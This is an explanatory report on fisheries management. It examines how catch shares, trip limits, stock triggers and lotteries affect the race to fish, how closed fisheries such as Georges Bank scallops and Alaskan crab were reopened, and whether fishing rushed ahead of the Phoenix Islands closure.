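The number of boats fell further than the number of quota holders because several holders increasingly fished their quotas from one boat. Szymkowiak and colleagues do not attribute all of this decline to the new rules, since they had no comparison fishery. Catch limits also fell, especially in the later years, and a smaller catch gives owners a reason to share a boat under any system. The longer season is much harder to explain another way. The fleet had needed only days to catch the limit, but it began to take months as soon as nobody else could catch a holder's share.

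### From a common total to a share

A catch share program divides the total allowable catch before anyone goes fishing. The North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Twenty-Year Review of the Pacific Halibut and Sablefish Individual Fishing Quota* (2016) sets out the rules in Alaska. Each owner holds a percentage of the shares for an area. Every year, regulators set the area's total allowable catch and convert each percentage into pounds. Someone with 0.1 percent would get 40,000 pounds if the limit were 40 million pounds, and 20,000 if it dropped to 20 million. The owner can land those pounds at any time in the season.

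Officials based the first shares on past catches, which can encourage people to fish more beforehand to build a record. Later newcomers generally have to buy shares from existing holders. In Alaska, most buyers of shares for ordinary fishing boats must have worked at least 150 days as crew on a US commercial fishing boat. The rules also cap how much one person can hold and how much one boat can land. For halibut, the boat limit is 0.5 percent of the total across all areas. Some shares come in small blocks, and the rules limit how many an owner can combine so that beginners can always find a small amount for sale.

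Catch shares are harder to enforce than a derby, because officials must check every boat against its own allowance instead of tracking only the fleet's total catch. In Sustainable Fisheries UW's *Some Facts About Catch Shares*, the fisheries scientist Ray Hilborn notes that most programmes require an observer on each trip and make the boat's owner pay. An observer costs a small boat as much as a large one, so some owners with little quota can't afford to keep fishing and have to sell.

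Dividing the catch into fixed shares removes the reward for speed, as in the ten-boat example, even if nobody may sell their share. Allowing trade lets owners retire boats that the slower fishery no longer needs. This saves money, but it also prompts most of the complaints about catch shares.

### Thirty-nine fisheries and their controls

Alaskan halibut may be an unusually favourable case, since supporters of catch shares cite it so often. *Catch shares slow the race to fish* (Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, 2017) provides a broader test, a matched comparison of 39 US fisheries including cod, scallops, red snapper and sablefish as well as halibut. For example, if a season grew by two months with catch shares and by one month in the control fishery, the estimated effect would be one month.

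They measured how unevenly the catch was spread across months with the Gini coefficient, which economists normally use for income inequality. It is zero if boats land the same amount every month, and it approaches one as they land everything in fewer months. If landings are equal in n months and zero in the rest, the coefficient is 1 − n/12, so a three-month season scores 0.75 and a four-month season 0.67.

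Birkenbach and colleagues estimated the average effect with one model of all the fisheries and with a meta-analysis of separate estimates for each pair. Seasons grew by about one month on average, according to KPBS's *The Race To Fish Slows Down* (2017).

A month seems modest compared with what happened to halibut, for two likely reasons. Other rules had already lengthened the season in some of the fisheries, so there was little racing left to stop. Monthly data also can't distinguish a two-day derby from four weeks of steady fishing in the same month, so a fishery could go from the first to the second, a large improvement, with no change in its score.

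Boats moving between a fishery and its control would have distorted the result, but distance and limits on licences kept most of them from doing so. However, managers did not introduce catch shares at random. If they chose the fisheries with the worst races, the average effect would overstate the effect in milder cases. Some very large fisheries, including Alaskan pollock, are also missing because only annual figures were available for the relevant years.

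### Why some seasons got shorter

Birkenbach and colleagues' price study lists results for each fishery. Landings became significantly more spread out in at least 18 of the 39 fisheries, but significantly more bunched in at least seven. All seven are part of the New England or West Coast groundfish fisheries, where the same boats catch many species that live near the seabed. In New England, the cod season got longer while the seasons for haddock, redfish and two kinds of flounder got shorter. On the West Coast, sablefish landings became much more spread out for boats using fixed gear such as hooks and traps, but slightly more bunched for trawlers, which also catch many other fish.

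In a 2017 Duke University announcement, *Catch shares slow the 'race to fish'*, David Kaczan, who worked on the study, offers the explanation that fishermen may hurry through their minor species to leave time to pursue the valuable ones more carefully. Birkenbach, Cojocaru and colleagues turned this into a model in *Seasonal Harvest Patterns in Multispecies Fisheries*. In the model, a boat owner has a yearly quota for each of several species and decides each month how much effort to spend on each one, up to the most the boat can manage.

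Much depends on whether landing more fish lowers the price. In the model, the price of a species is a − bnH, where H is each boat's monthly catch, n is the number of boats, and b is how much the price falls for each extra unit the fleet lands. Suppose fish sell for $5 a kilogram, less one cent for every tonne the fleet lands that month. Landing 240 tonnes in January would bring a price of $2.60 a kilogram and earn $624,000. Landing 20 tonnes a month all year would bring $4.80 a kilogram and earn $1,152,000.

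If b is zero, owners gain nothing by waiting, because money is worth more now than later and fish are easier to catch before the fleet has thinned them out. In that case, an owner with only one species to fish for catches their whole quota in the first month. Individual quotas therefore spread out a season only if owners also have a reason to wait, such as higher prices for a steady supply.

An owner who fishes for two species may hold back the one whose price falls more easily under heavy landings and catch the other in the early months. Birkenbach and colleagues tested this on Norwegian trawlers that fish for cod, haddock and saithe, a cheaper relative of cod. They found that catches of a species tended to spread out where heavy landings lowered its price, and that spreading out the catch of a valuable species could bring forward the catch of a cheaper one. New England fits this pattern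 less well. Haddock is one of the more valuable species there and its price rose under catch shares, yet its season contracted, and the flounders also sell for a high price per pound.

A season can get shorter under catch shares without a race, since a boat that fishes faster doesn't reduce what the others can catch. The Gini coefficient measures when boats fish but not why, so a fleet that fishes at the same time because of good weather or spawning fish gets the same score as a derby. In a reopened fishery, fixed shares could therefore prevent a race and still leave a crowded first month, especially if the fish are easiest to catch just after the ban.

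### Mixed effects on prices

If boats race less, more of the catch should reach shops fresh, and prices should rise. Birkenbach and colleagues looked for a price rise in the same 39 fisheries, using the three years before and after each change. They compared each fishery's prices with a worldwide index of seafood prices and, separately, with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other US fisheries chosen to match the fishery's earlier prices.

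Among the 29 fisheries that passed checks on whether the index was a fair comparison, prices rose in 20 and fell in nine. Twelve of the rises and five of the falls were statistically significant. Under a more cautious way of calculating the uncertainty, which kept 33 fisheries, only five rises and five falls were significant. With the synthetic controls, which covered 36 fisheries, only two rises and three falls were significant.

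All three price falls were among Gulf of Mexico groupers. Their catch shares began in January 2010, and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill followed in April. Prices were above those of the synthetic controls until the spill, so the later drop is probably weak evidence about the effect of catch shares.

The index method gives a total gain of $38.3 million a year, about 18 percent of the fisheries' earlier revenue. More than half comes from Alaskan halibut. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from $17.2 million to $59.4 million, but under the more cautious calculation the interval includes zero. Prices tended to rise more in fisheries where the season had lengthened more, which supports the idea that slower fishing opens up better markets. But higher prices are not a good test of whether a race has ended, because owners who no longer have to hurry may prefer to fish when costs are lowest,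 even if they then sell at a lower price.

### Staying in port during a storm

The evidence on safety is clearer. Deaths are too rare in most fisheries for a simple count to reveal much. In *The effect of rights-based fisheries management on risk taking and fishing safety* (2016), Lisa Pfeiffer and Trevor Gratz instead studied whether skippers started trips in bad weather, a decision that comes up far more often. They used records from West Coast sablefish boats with fixed gear. This fishery had a nine-day season in 1994, according to KQED's *Study program to protect fish is saving fishermen's lives too*, and later adopted catch shares.

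The University of Washington's *Dangerous fishing may be endangered* (2016) reports that fishing on the windiest days fell by 79 percent under catch shares. NOAA Fisheries' *Dangerous fishing may be endangered* adds that the rate of safety incidents reported by the Coast Guard fell by 87 percent. The second figure is a before-and-after comparison, so better boats or equipment could account for part of the drop. The change in windy-day fishing is better evidence about racing, because a guaranteed share should affect a skipper's decision to go out in high wind. A skipper who waits out a three-day gale loses a third of a nine-day derby, but with a quota can catch those fish the following week.

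*A Safer Catch?* extends the analysis to individual quota programmes around the United States. Fishermen generally became less willing to go out in poor weather, to varying degrees. Szymkowiak and colleagues describe a workshop where crew members in Alaska said they could now avoid storms and sleep more at sea. Federal safety researchers also concluded that hazards had probably declined there, but people continued to die in both fisheries, where catch shares had removed only one of many reasons to take risks.

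### Who gained and who paid

Many objections to catch shares concern who receives them. Governments usually favour people with the largest past catches, who often pay nothing for their shares, while the next generation has to buy theirs. According to Hilborn's summary for Sustainable Fisheries UW, some of the first recipients become millionaires when the fishery grows more profitable, then stop fishing and sell or lease out their right to a public resource.

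One reply is that most fisheries had already limited the number of permits, so a small group already had exclusive access. That was not true of the Alaskan halibut fishery, where entry was open before 1995. A better reply is that governments do not have to give shares away. They could tax each sale or lease, or take back part of the quota every year and auction it. Under either approach, owners would have a guaranteed catch for the season and no reason to race. The US had adopted neither when Hilborn wrote. Governments, foundations and fishing groups have funded Hilborn's research, as has the Environmental Defense Fund, which supports catch shares.

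Consolidation is partly intended, since a derby fleet has too many boats, but it can go further than people want. Mongabay reported in 2017 that the number of groundfish vessels in New England fell from 601 to 450 after catch shares began, and that about 85 percent of earnings went to 20 percent of fishing operations. Some fleets were shrinking before they adopted catch shares, so catch shares may not have caused all of the decline.

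Alaska's limits on ownership appear to have helped limit consolidation. Boats under 35 feet made up 38 percent of the active halibut fleet before quotas and an average of 35 percent afterwards. Revenue did become more concentrated. It was most concentrated among sablefish boats that process their catch on board, where a standard index of market concentration reached nearly 1,400 in 2014, just below 1,500, the upper limit for an unconcentrated market under US merger guidelines.

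The rules were less successful at keeping quota in the hands of people who fish. Alaska bans most leasing and requires many owners to be on board, but it let the first recipients hire skippers instead. Hired skippers landed 13 percent of the halibut in 1995, 46 percent at the peak in 2010, and 38 percent in 2014. Their share of sablefish rose from 12 to 55 percent over the same period. Quota holders receive about half or more of the revenue from these trips. Later buyers do have to be on board, but some reportedly do no fishing.

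Crew members lost jobs as boats left and the remaining ones needed fewer crew. Szymkowiak and colleagues cite an estimate of several thousand jobs lost in Alaska's halibut and sablefish fisheries. Crew members at the workshop said their percentage of each boat's revenue had also fallen, because more people were competing for fewer jobs, but that their earnings over a season had generally risen and become more predictable. Only 18 people attended, including boat owners, and people who had left fishing were probably less likely to come.

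*The distributional outcomes of rights based management in fisheries* reports that after individual quotas were introduced, average daily payments to captains, crew and vessel owners fell slightly, but inequality declined and workers' pay varied less from season to season. Even with slightly lower daily pay, the remaining workers can earn more over a season if their jobs last longer, but none of these gains help people whose jobs disappeared.

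The main obstacle for newcomers is the price of quota. Linda Behnken, who heads an association of Alaskan longline fishermen, told Mongabay in 2017 that halibut quota cost about $60 a pound in parts of Alaska. At that price, the right to land 20,000 pounds a year would cost $1.2 million, not including a boat. Newcomers have still held more than half of the halibut shares since 2009. But the rate of entry has dropped considerably over the life of the programme, even though the government offers loans and requires small blocks of quota to stay available.

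### Is it the share or the limit that protects fish?

Catch shares slow boats down, but they don't necessarily rebuild fish stocks. Every catch-share system starts with a limit on the total catch, and that limit alone may account for most of the rebuilding. Hilborn concludes that fleet-wide limits do more to keep fisheries within their targets than dividing those limits among individuals.

*Effects of Management Tactics on Meeting Conservation Objectives* reaches a similar conclusion for groundfish off western North America. Managers generally kept stocks within their targets even where fishers shared one catch limit instead of holding individual quotas. Several ways of dividing the catch could work, as long as the limits followed scientific advice and officials enforced them. The researchers warn that they probably underestimated the effect of catch shares in British Columbia, because nearly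 all the groundfish stocks they studied there were already under catch shares, leaving few others for comparison.

Dividing the catch into fixed shares slows the fishing down, which can make the total limit easier to enforce than it was in the halibut derbies. But if regulators set that limit too high, boats will still overfish, just without racing.

### Cooperatives, community quotas and trip limits

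Catch shares can go to groups as well as individuals. When West Coast groundfish trawlers moved to catch shares in 2011, boats that delivered to plants on shore received individual quotas, while the fleets that processed Pacific whiting at sea formed cooperatives. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *West Coast Groundfish Trawl Catch Share Program* (2017) describes both systems. In New England, groups called sectors receive part of the catch, and their members negotiate how to divide it. A group allocation stops groups from racing each other, but members could still race among themselves if they failed to agree. Such a race is probably easier to avoid in a small fleet whose owners know one another.

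Alaska also reserves part of the catch for communities. In 1988, Paul Fuhs, the mayor of Unalaska/Dutch Harbor, proposed giving villages in western Alaska 10 percent of the Bering Sea groundfish in any programme that restricted access. Many of these villages had never had the money to build a fleet, so a division based on past catches would have shut them out just as the fishery became valuable. The council first adopted community quotas for pollock in 1991 and later included halibut and sablefish. These quotas partly address the complaint that existing owners receive shares for free, while still setting aside a fixed amount that outside boats can't take by arriving sooner.

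Trip limits cap what a boat may land on each trip or in each week without guaranteeing it any part of the season's total. Suppose each of ten boats may land 10 tonnes a week from a common limit of 1,000 tonnes. The season lasts ten weeks, each boat lands 100 tonnes, and a faster boat gains nothing. But an owner who stays in port for one stormy week lands only 91 tonnes, because the other boats catch most of what that boat left behind. If ten more boats join, the season shrinks to five weeks and each boat gets 50 tonnes. Trip limits can therefore stop owners from racing with bigger engines, but owners still gain by going out in bad weather and by joining the fishery.

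## How have closed fisheries been reopened without a rush?

When US regulators let scallop boats back onto part of Georges Bank, a fishing ground off New England, in 1999, they limited both the catch on each trip and the number of trips per boat. Limiting only the catch per trip leaves boats competing to make more trips. Officials elsewhere have reopened fisheries with quotas that owners already held, with a low catch target for the whole coast, or with a lottery. These cases are well known partly because they were orderly, so they show how a controlled reopening can work but not how often one fails.

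| Fishery | Closed | First limit after reopening | Who could fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georges Bank scallops | 1994 to 1999 | 9.4 million pounds | existing permit holders, up to three trips each at first |
| Bristol Bay red king crab | 2021 to 2023 | 2.15 million pounds | existing quota holders and communities |
| Bering Sea snow crab | 2022 to 2024 | 4.72 million pounds | existing quota holders and communities |
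| Atlantic striped bass | up to five years, ending around 1990 | a low target fishing rate | anglers without a cap on numbers; each state divided its own catch |
| Florida goliath grouper | 1990 to 2023 | 200 fish | lottery winners, one fish each |

### Three trips each on Georges Bank

In December 1994 the US government closed three large areas off New England to protect cod, haddock and flounder. It kept scallop boats out too, because their dredges catch young flatfish and disturb spawning. The scallops then multiplied. By 1998, the closed areas held nearly 80 percent of the region's scallops by weight, according to *Integrated Management of the Sea Scallop Fishery in the Northeast USA* (Rago, Murawski and colleagues, 2000). About 250 boats were still fishing for scallops nearby. With so many scallops in the closed areas and so many boats close by, whether reopening set off a race would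 depend on the rules for access.

The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Fisheries of the Northeastern United States; Atlantic Sea Scallop Fishery* (1999) limited each boat's trips and catch when it reopened the southern part of one closed area on June 15, 1999. Full-time and part-time boats got up to three trips each and occasional boats got one, with a maximum of 10,000 pounds of scallop meat per trip. If 250 boats each made three full trips, they would land 7.5 million pounds, less than the total limit of 9.4 million, so an owner who waited until August would still find scallops left under the limit.

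Each trip also used up ten of a boat's 120 fishing days for the year, however short the trip was. Boats on the reopened ground landed about 2,700 pounds a day at first, so they could catch a full trip's worth in about four days and lose the other six. Regulators set the ten-day deduction so that the reopening would not increase the total amount of fishing, but it also made the trips less rewarding. In 2000, catches on the open grounds rose above 1,000 pounds a day, so ten days there yielded about as much as one trip to a reopened area. The main remaining reason to make the trip was the higher price of large scallops.

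Fishing on the reopened ground was calm in the summer of 1999. An average of 18 boats a day were there during the first 108 days. By October 1 they had landed 43 percent of the limit, the equivalent of about 400 full trips, although the fleet could have made roughly 750.

In October, regulators allowed three more trips per boat. The average rose to 33 boats a day, and nearly 40 percent of all the fishing took place in the last six weeks or so. The increase was partly because catches outside the area were poor and autumn storms were coming. But the boats were also competing for a shared cap of 387 tonnes on yellowtail flounder, which the dredges caught by accident. Regulators had not divided the cap among the boats, and the area would close when the fleet reached it. By October 1, the fleet had used about 60 percent of the cap.

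In the summer, crews had radioed each other the locations of flounder so that everyone could avoid them. Once closure was near, an owner who avoided flounder would give up scallops and get little in return. The fleet spread out, and its flounder catch per pound of scallops more than doubled. Rago and colleagues write that the fishery became "less cooperative and more competitive" as the quota approached. The National Marine Fisheries Service stopped new trips on November 2 because of the flounder cap (*Fisheries of the Northeastern United States*, 1999). Boats had landed about 6 million pounds of scallops by then.

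Regulators could also have split the flounder cap among boats. An equal split among 250 boats would have given each about 3,400 pounds, enough for nearly three full trips at the summer's average rate of flounder catch. Crews careful to avoid flounder would have kept the benefit for themselves. But observers were on board for only about 23 percent of fishing days, so officials could not have checked each boat against its own allowance.

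The scallop limit was too high. Officials had estimated the stock by towing dredges and assuming that a dredge picks up 25 percent of the scallops in its path. Gedamke, DuPaul and Hoenig (2005), in *Index-Removal Estimates of Dredge Efficiency for Sea Scallops on Georges Bank*, compared surveys from before and after the opening and concluded that the true figure was probably 45 to 50 percent, which would mean there were about half as many scallops as officials thought. Since officials had set the limit as a fixed percentage of the stock, a correct estimate would have given a limit of about 5 million pounds. The fleet took more than that even though it stopped early, and without the flounder cap it could have taken far more.

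Regulators reopened parts of all three areas in 2000, one after another, so that they had only one to watch at a time. Madagascar's experience supported the opposite approach, since opening several octopus grounds together reduced crowding there, but crowding matters less when each boat has a fixed number of trips. Regulators worried more about enforcement. Comments in the Federal Register (2000), the US government's official journal, include reports that crews had regularly transferred scallops illegally from the reopened area. The agency responded by checking each boat's position by satellite twice an hour. It also excluded boats with a type of permit that anyone could obtain, because there was no limit on how many there could be.

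Another commenter warned that the programme would encourage a derby, especially if officials granted extra trips partway through the season. The agency replied that this had not been a significant problem in 1999. Its reply fairly describes the summer, but what happened in October supports the warning.

Temporary access later became routine. In 2001 regulators kept the three areas closed to scallop boats but opened two areas further south, and they have since rotated access among such areas. The 2025 limits were close to a catch share. Each full-time boat could catch 12,000 pounds in each of two areas, according to NOAA Fisheries.

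### Crab boats that already had their quotas

Crab boats off Alaska used to race, as halibut boats did. In 2004, about 250 boats took three days to catch the year's red king crab in Bristol Bay. Catch shares began the next year, and fewer than 100 boats fished in a season that lasted three months.

Alaska has closed and reopened the Bristol Bay red king crab fishery both with and without catch shares, which allows an unusually direct comparison. Officials closed it in 1994 and 1995 because there were too few crab. When it reopened in 1996, boats shared one catch limit, and the season lasted about four days. KDLG's *After two-year closure, lucrative Bristol Bay red king crab fishery reopens* (2023) reports that officials closed it again in 2021 and that it stayed closed for two seasons.

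The second reopening followed an annual test. Officials survey the seabed with trawls and open the fishery only if both the weight of mature females and a measure of the spawning stock exceed set thresholds, as they did in 2023. The Alaska Department of Fish and Game's *Bristol Bay Red King Crab Season Opens October 15* (2023) lists 1,935,000 pounds for individual quota holders and 215,000 pounds for community quotas. The season ran until January 15.

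Catch shares were not the only difference between 1996, when the season lasted four days, and 2023, when it lasted three months. The catch limit was lower in 2023, but that would have shortened the season, since boats reach a smaller limit sooner. The fleet was also much smaller, which lengthens a season under any rule, although catch shares had caused much of that decline. The official dates show only how long boats were allowed to fish, and crews may have finished weeks before January to sell before the holidays or move on to other work. The comparison is therefore good evidence that nobody had to race for a share of the catch, but weaker evidence of how quickly the crab came ashore.

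Bering Sea snow crab reopened in October 2024 after two cancelled seasons. When reopening depends on a stock test, boat owners can get little warning. KTOO's *In surprising move, Bering Sea snow crab fishery to reopen* (2024) reports that the state announced the opening on October 4 and boats could start on October 15. An owner who wanted to build a faster boat for opening day would not have known which year to build it for.

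When the Bering Sea snow crab fishery reopened in 2024, quota holders kept the percentage shares of the catch they had held before the closure, so nobody had to negotiate over who would get the crab, and a faster boat would not have won its owner more. The Alaska Department of Fish and Game's *Bering Sea Snow Crab Season Opens October 15* (2024) gave them at least seven months to land their shares. Inshore crews and trawler owners had no such agreed division of the catch when the northern cod fishery reopened that same year.

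When Bering Sea snow crab fishing resumed, the first limit was 4.72 million pounds, the smallest in the fishery's history (Alaska Public Media, *Bering Sea snow crab fishing to resume, but at an ultra-low level*, 2024). The limit nearly doubled to 9.3 million pounds in 2025 (Saving Seafood, 2025), and Reuther's *Bering Sea crabbers buoyed by increased catch limits this season* (2026) describes further increases in crab limits. Whether this counts as a surge depends on the baseline. The 2025 limit was well above the 5.6 million pounds allowed in the last season before the closure, when the stock had already collapsed, but far below the 45 million pounds allowed the season before that.

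Officials were cautious with red king crab too. In 2024, government scientists considered a total catch of up to 8.86 million pounds acceptable, including discarded crab, but the state allowed boats to land only 2.31 million (Alaska Department of Fish and Game's *Review of TACs* (2024)). Such caution makes owners and crews wait longer for their income to recover. Even a cautious limit depends on an accurate survey, as the scallop fishery showed.

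### A low fishing rate for striped bass

Striped bass migrate along the US East Coast, so one state can catch fish that another has protected. According to the Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission (2023), its plans for the species were only recommendations before 1984. Congress then required the states to adopt binding measures, and a 1985 plan protected the fish born in 1982, the first fairly large generation in almost a decade. Some states went further and banned all striped bass fishing, as Maryland did from 1985 to 1990.

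The 1985 plan included a rule that the restrictions could be relaxed once the three-year average count of young fish in Chesapeake Bay passed a set level, which happened in 1989 after an exceptionally good spawning year. Because the rule was already in place, the states didn't have to argue over what would count as recovery. However, a single good year can raise a three-year average above the set level even when the two years before it were poor.

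The states then reopened at a deliberately low fishing rate. The first target was a fishing mortality rate (F) of 0.25, which would remove about 22 percent of the fish in a year if nothing else killed them. That was roughly half the rate that scientists thought would produce the largest lasting catch. After the commission declared the stock rebuilt in 1995, it raised the target to 0.33, or about 28 percent. The reopening plan left each state to divide its own fish among anglers and commercial boats (Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission's *Atlantic Striped Bass Amendment 4*). Federal waters, which begin three miles from shore, have stayed closed.

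A low rate does not keep people away. Anglers made 247,000 trips for striped bass in 1990 and 691,000 in 1997, according to a fact sheet from the Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission (2002). Gordon's theory predicts such growth when fish become plentiful and anyone may join. But the growth took seven years, and because the figures start in 1990, the year of the reopening, they can't show whether fishing rose above its level before the bans. Anglers also had little reason to race one another, since the main controls were limits on the size of fish and on how many each person could keep.

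Those controls don't cap the total catch. If twice as many people go fishing, they can take twice as many fish, and some of the fish they release will also die. Anglers released about 30.7 million striped bass in 2020. The Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission (2022) assumes that 9 percent of released fish die, which would be 2.76 million, more than half of the striped bass killed by fishing that year.

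Assessors found the striped bass stock overfished in 2019, and the states cut the permitted catch. The Fisherman's *Striper Decision ’25* points out that the weight of spawning females in 2023 was about the same as in 1995, when officials had called the stock rebuilt. The decline is hard to blame on the reopening because it came so late and because spawning success also varies from year to year. But it shows that a cautious reopening doesn't protect a stock for long if the number of people fishing can keep growing.

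### Two hundred grouper tags

In 1990, Florida banned people from keeping goliath grouper, which can weigh several hundred pounds and are easy to catch. The state approved a small harvest in March 2022 (Florida Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission, *FWC approves limited recreational harvest of goliath grouper in state waters*, 2022). Anglers entered a lottery for up to 200 tags, each good for one fish.

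People applied in October 2022 to a lottery for tags to use in a season that ran from March to May 2023. Entry cost $10 plus fees. Winners could keep only a young fish between 24 and 36 inches long, caught with hook and line outside certain closed areas. Each winner had three months to use the tag and could not lose it to a quicker angler.

A lottery can still attract a crowd, since anyone who thinks a tag is worth more than the fee has a reason to enter. If 4,000 people apply for 200 tags, each has a 5 percent chance, and another thousand applicants would lower it to 4 percent. But these people compete by filling in forms instead of by fishing. Their fees add up to some waste, but much less than if each applicant had bought a bigger engine. People would spend more to win if they could enter many times or resell their tags at a high price, though Florida's tags are not transferable.

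The state issued all 200 tags in 2023, but Florida Sportsman reports that only 26 holders said they had caught a fish. This was not a rush, but it is a weak test of the rules, because with only 200 fish available across the whole state, few people would have invested in catching them faster under any rule. A state commissioner had argued that the harvest would help officials estimate the stock (FOX 35 Orlando's *State backs limited fishing of goliath grouper* (2021)), but 26 fish add little information. Dive operators had opposed killing any goliath grouper. Most permit holders who answered a survey were satisfied, and the state kept essentially the same rules for 2024.

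### What each device does

A low catch limit at reopening reduces what owners gain by adding capacity. In the earlier example of ten boats sharing 1,000 tonnes, the first owner to double a boat's capacity gained about $82,000 worth of fish at a cost of $40,000. With a limit of 500 tonnes, the gain would be $41,000, barely more than the cost. At 2,000 tonnes it would be $164,000. A low limit weakens the incentive to race but doesn't remove it, and the incentive returns as officials raise the limit unless they have used the time to divide the catch.

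Assigned trips and quotas remove the reward for racing if two conditions hold. The assignments must add up to no more than the total limit, or the last boats will have nothing left to catch, and no other shared limit may end the season early. The scallop reopening met both conditions in the summer but neither in October. Three more full trips for each of 250 boats would have come to 7.5 million pounds, but only about 5.4 million remained under the limit, and the flounder cap was running out even faster.

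A lottery suits a catch that is too small to divide among everyone who wants a share. If officials had split 200 grouper among all of Florida's anglers, each would have received less than one fish. But most applicants in a lottery get nothing, however much they depend on the fishery. Recreational anglers may accept that more readily than a crew with a boat to pay off.

A stock trigger lets a fishery reopen only when officials judge the stock large enough, rather than on a set date, which makes the opening hard to plan for. Alaska's version can also close the fishery again, because officials repeat the test every year. But a trigger doesn't prevent a race once it is met. The red king crab fishery stayed closed in 1994 and 1995 because there were too few crab, and once officials judged that there were enough, boats still caught the season's crab in about four days. Dividing the catch addresses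 the race but doesn't ensure that the stock is large enough to fish, so a reopening may need both measures.

### What to settle before opening day

Regulators have to settle who may take part before they can decide what each participant will get. Scallop regulators could promise each boat three trips only because they had already stopped issuing new permits of that kind. They also had to settle the allocations before anyone sailed. Once a season is under way, owners of the fastest boats have a reason to delay an agreement, because they benefit from every day without one.

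Any other cap that can end the season needs the same treatment, including a cap on a species nobody is trying to catch. Officials must also be able to check whether people keep to their allowances. Before the 1999 opening, the government trained 44 new observers, and full-time and part-time scallop boats had already carried satellite trackers for a year.

A trigger works best if officials choose it long before it is likely to be met, when nobody knows which year the fishery will reopen. Officials set the trigger in the striped bass plan about four years ahead. The Canadian government changed the threshold for northern cod the year before it ended the moratorium, and had to defend both decisions at once.

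Officials can wait until shortly before a fishery reopens to set the first catch limit. Alaska set its crab limits nine to eleven days before the boats went out, and this didn't set off a race because every owner already knew their percentage of the catch. Waiting also lets officials use the latest survey. If a limit turns out to be too low, they can raise it the following year, but the scallop limit was too high, and the fleet had already landed its 6 million pounds by the time anyone knew.

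## Do people also rush before a ban begins or shares are handed out?

Officials usually announce a ban before it takes effect, so people have time to use what they are about to lose. They may also use more if they expect officials to base future rights on past use. Both rushes come before any reopening but can affect it by leaving fewer fish to recover and more boats waiting to return.

### The last months before the Phoenix Islands closed

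On January 1, 2015, the island nation of Kiribati closed its Phoenix Islands Protected Area to all commercial fishing. The area covers about 408,000 square kilometres of the central Pacific, roughly the size of California. In *The blue paradox*, McDermott, Meng and colleagues (2019) tested whether boats had fished harder there once a closure seemed likely. They used satellite tracking from 2012 to 2016 to count daily fishing hours per 1,000 square kilometres. As a control, they used the waters around Kiribati's other two island chains, the Line and Gilbert Islands, 500 to 1,000 km away. Boats there catch mostly the same kinds of tuna under similar rules but faced no closure.

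Nobody recorded when captains first expected the ban, so McDermott and colleagues used September 1, 2013, when Google search activity first pointed to a possible full closure. Until then, fishing had followed almost the same course in the protected area and the control region. Over the next 16 months, it rose by 130 percent in the protected area relative to the control region, where it hardly changed. The extra fishing equalled the amount the ban prevented in its first year and a half. The fish may have needed more than a year and a half to recover, especially as boats were already overfishing some of the tuna, but nobody measured the stock directly.

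A rush like this can also hide a later surge. Suppose boats normally fish a ground for 100 hours a week, but fish it for 230 hours a week in the last year before it closes and 150 hours a week after it reopens. Fishing after the reopening is 50 percent above normal, but anyone who used the final year as the baseline would report a fall of 35 percent.

Hanich, Rotjan and colleagues (2018) argue in *Unraveling the blue paradox* that a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, increased fishing across several countries' waters and the high seas, and that the closure played no part. The control region partly answers this, because a change that affected all of Kiribati's waters equally would not have opened a gap between them. But El Niño moves tuna eastward, and the Phoenix Islands lie between the other two chains, so it may not have affected all three equally. McDermott and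 colleagues also adjusted for sea surface temperature, and their estimate barely changed. The gap began to open in late 2013, which is early for El Niño to explain. Captains probably responded to the coming ban, but the 130 percent increase may include some fishing that warmer water would have brought anyway.

Good fishing can easily look like a rush, as a second closure shows. On September 15, 2016, President Obama created a marine monument off New England, and most commercial fishing there had to stop two months later. Lynham (2022), in *Fishing activity before closure, during closure, and after reopening*, found that several tuna boats entered the area during those two months, although none had fished there at that time of year in 2014 or 2015. But activity just outside the boundary also rose, so the boats probably came because fishing was good that autumn. The two months also fell outside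 the area's main squid and mackerel seasons. Boats had less time to rush than they did during the 16 months' notice in the Phoenix Islands, but the monument was a minor fishing ground to begin with, so we can't tell from this case how much the length of notice matters.

### Why hurry when nobody owns the fish?

Landowners have a reason to act before a restriction begins. Some in North Carolina cut down their forest before red-cockaded woodpeckers could settle in it, which would have limited how they could use the land under the US Endangered Species Act of 1973. They owned the timber, so they could choose when to sell it. Fishers on the open sea don't own fish until they catch them. According to Gordon's theory, they should already have been fishing up to the point where more effort loses money, so a coming ban should not make another trip profitable.

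McDermott and colleagues offer three possible explanations. First, the fishery might not yet have reached that point, in which case the news could have brought boats in sooner. Second, Kiribati sold a limited number of fishing days to purse seiners, boats that encircle tuna with a net, which kept some competitors out. But the scheme did not cover the many longline boats at the time. Third, crews who knew the area well may have earned profits that outsiders could not compete away. The fleets that already fished there most, above all South Korea's, accounted for most of the increase, roughly in proportion to their earlier fishing. This fits the third explanation, though better fishing conditions could also have led every fleet to expand in proportion.

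McDermott and colleagues call what happened a race to fish. In this report, it counts as a race only if captains hurry partly because other boats would otherwise take the fish first. A captain who makes extra trips only because the ground is about to close is trying to beat a deadline, which stays the same however fast other boats fish.

### Oil and the green paradox

Economists have studied the same problem in climate policy. Sinn (2015), in *The Green Paradox*, argues that policies meant to reduce future demand for fossil fuels could lead owners to extract them sooner, which would speed up global warming. Van der Ploeg and Withagen, in *Global Warming and the Green Paradox*, call it a "weak" green paradox when the announcement of a future carbon tax has this effect.

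*Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation* (Norman and Schlenker, 2024) uses a simple model of oil sales. Owners hold a stock of oil, S₀, that costs nothing to extract. They spread their sales over time only if the price rises at the rate of interest, δ; otherwise they would do better to sell everything at once or to wait. Buyers use about η percent less oil for each 1 percent rise in price. If owners eventually sell all the oil, sales at time t are δηS₀e^(−δηt). With an interest rate of 3 percent and η at 0.59, they sell about 1.8 percent of the stock in the first year and slightly less each year after that.

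Suppose that a law passed in 2010 requires oil use to be 83 percent lower from 2050 onward. Without the law, use would not have fallen that far until 2110. The law stops owners from selling about 14 percent of the original stock in those 60 years, so they sell that oil before 2050 instead, which lowers the price and raises consumption from the start.

The 83 percent comes from the Waxman-Markey bill, a US climate bill of 2009 and 2010 that never became law. Norman and Schlenker measured traders' daily expectations using a prediction market where people bet on the bill's chances. When those chances rose, the price of oil for future delivery fell, especially for later delivery dates. The effect was stronger on days when the odds moved a lot. Most of those moves followed committee meetings scheduled well in advance, so oil prices are unlikely to have driven the odds.

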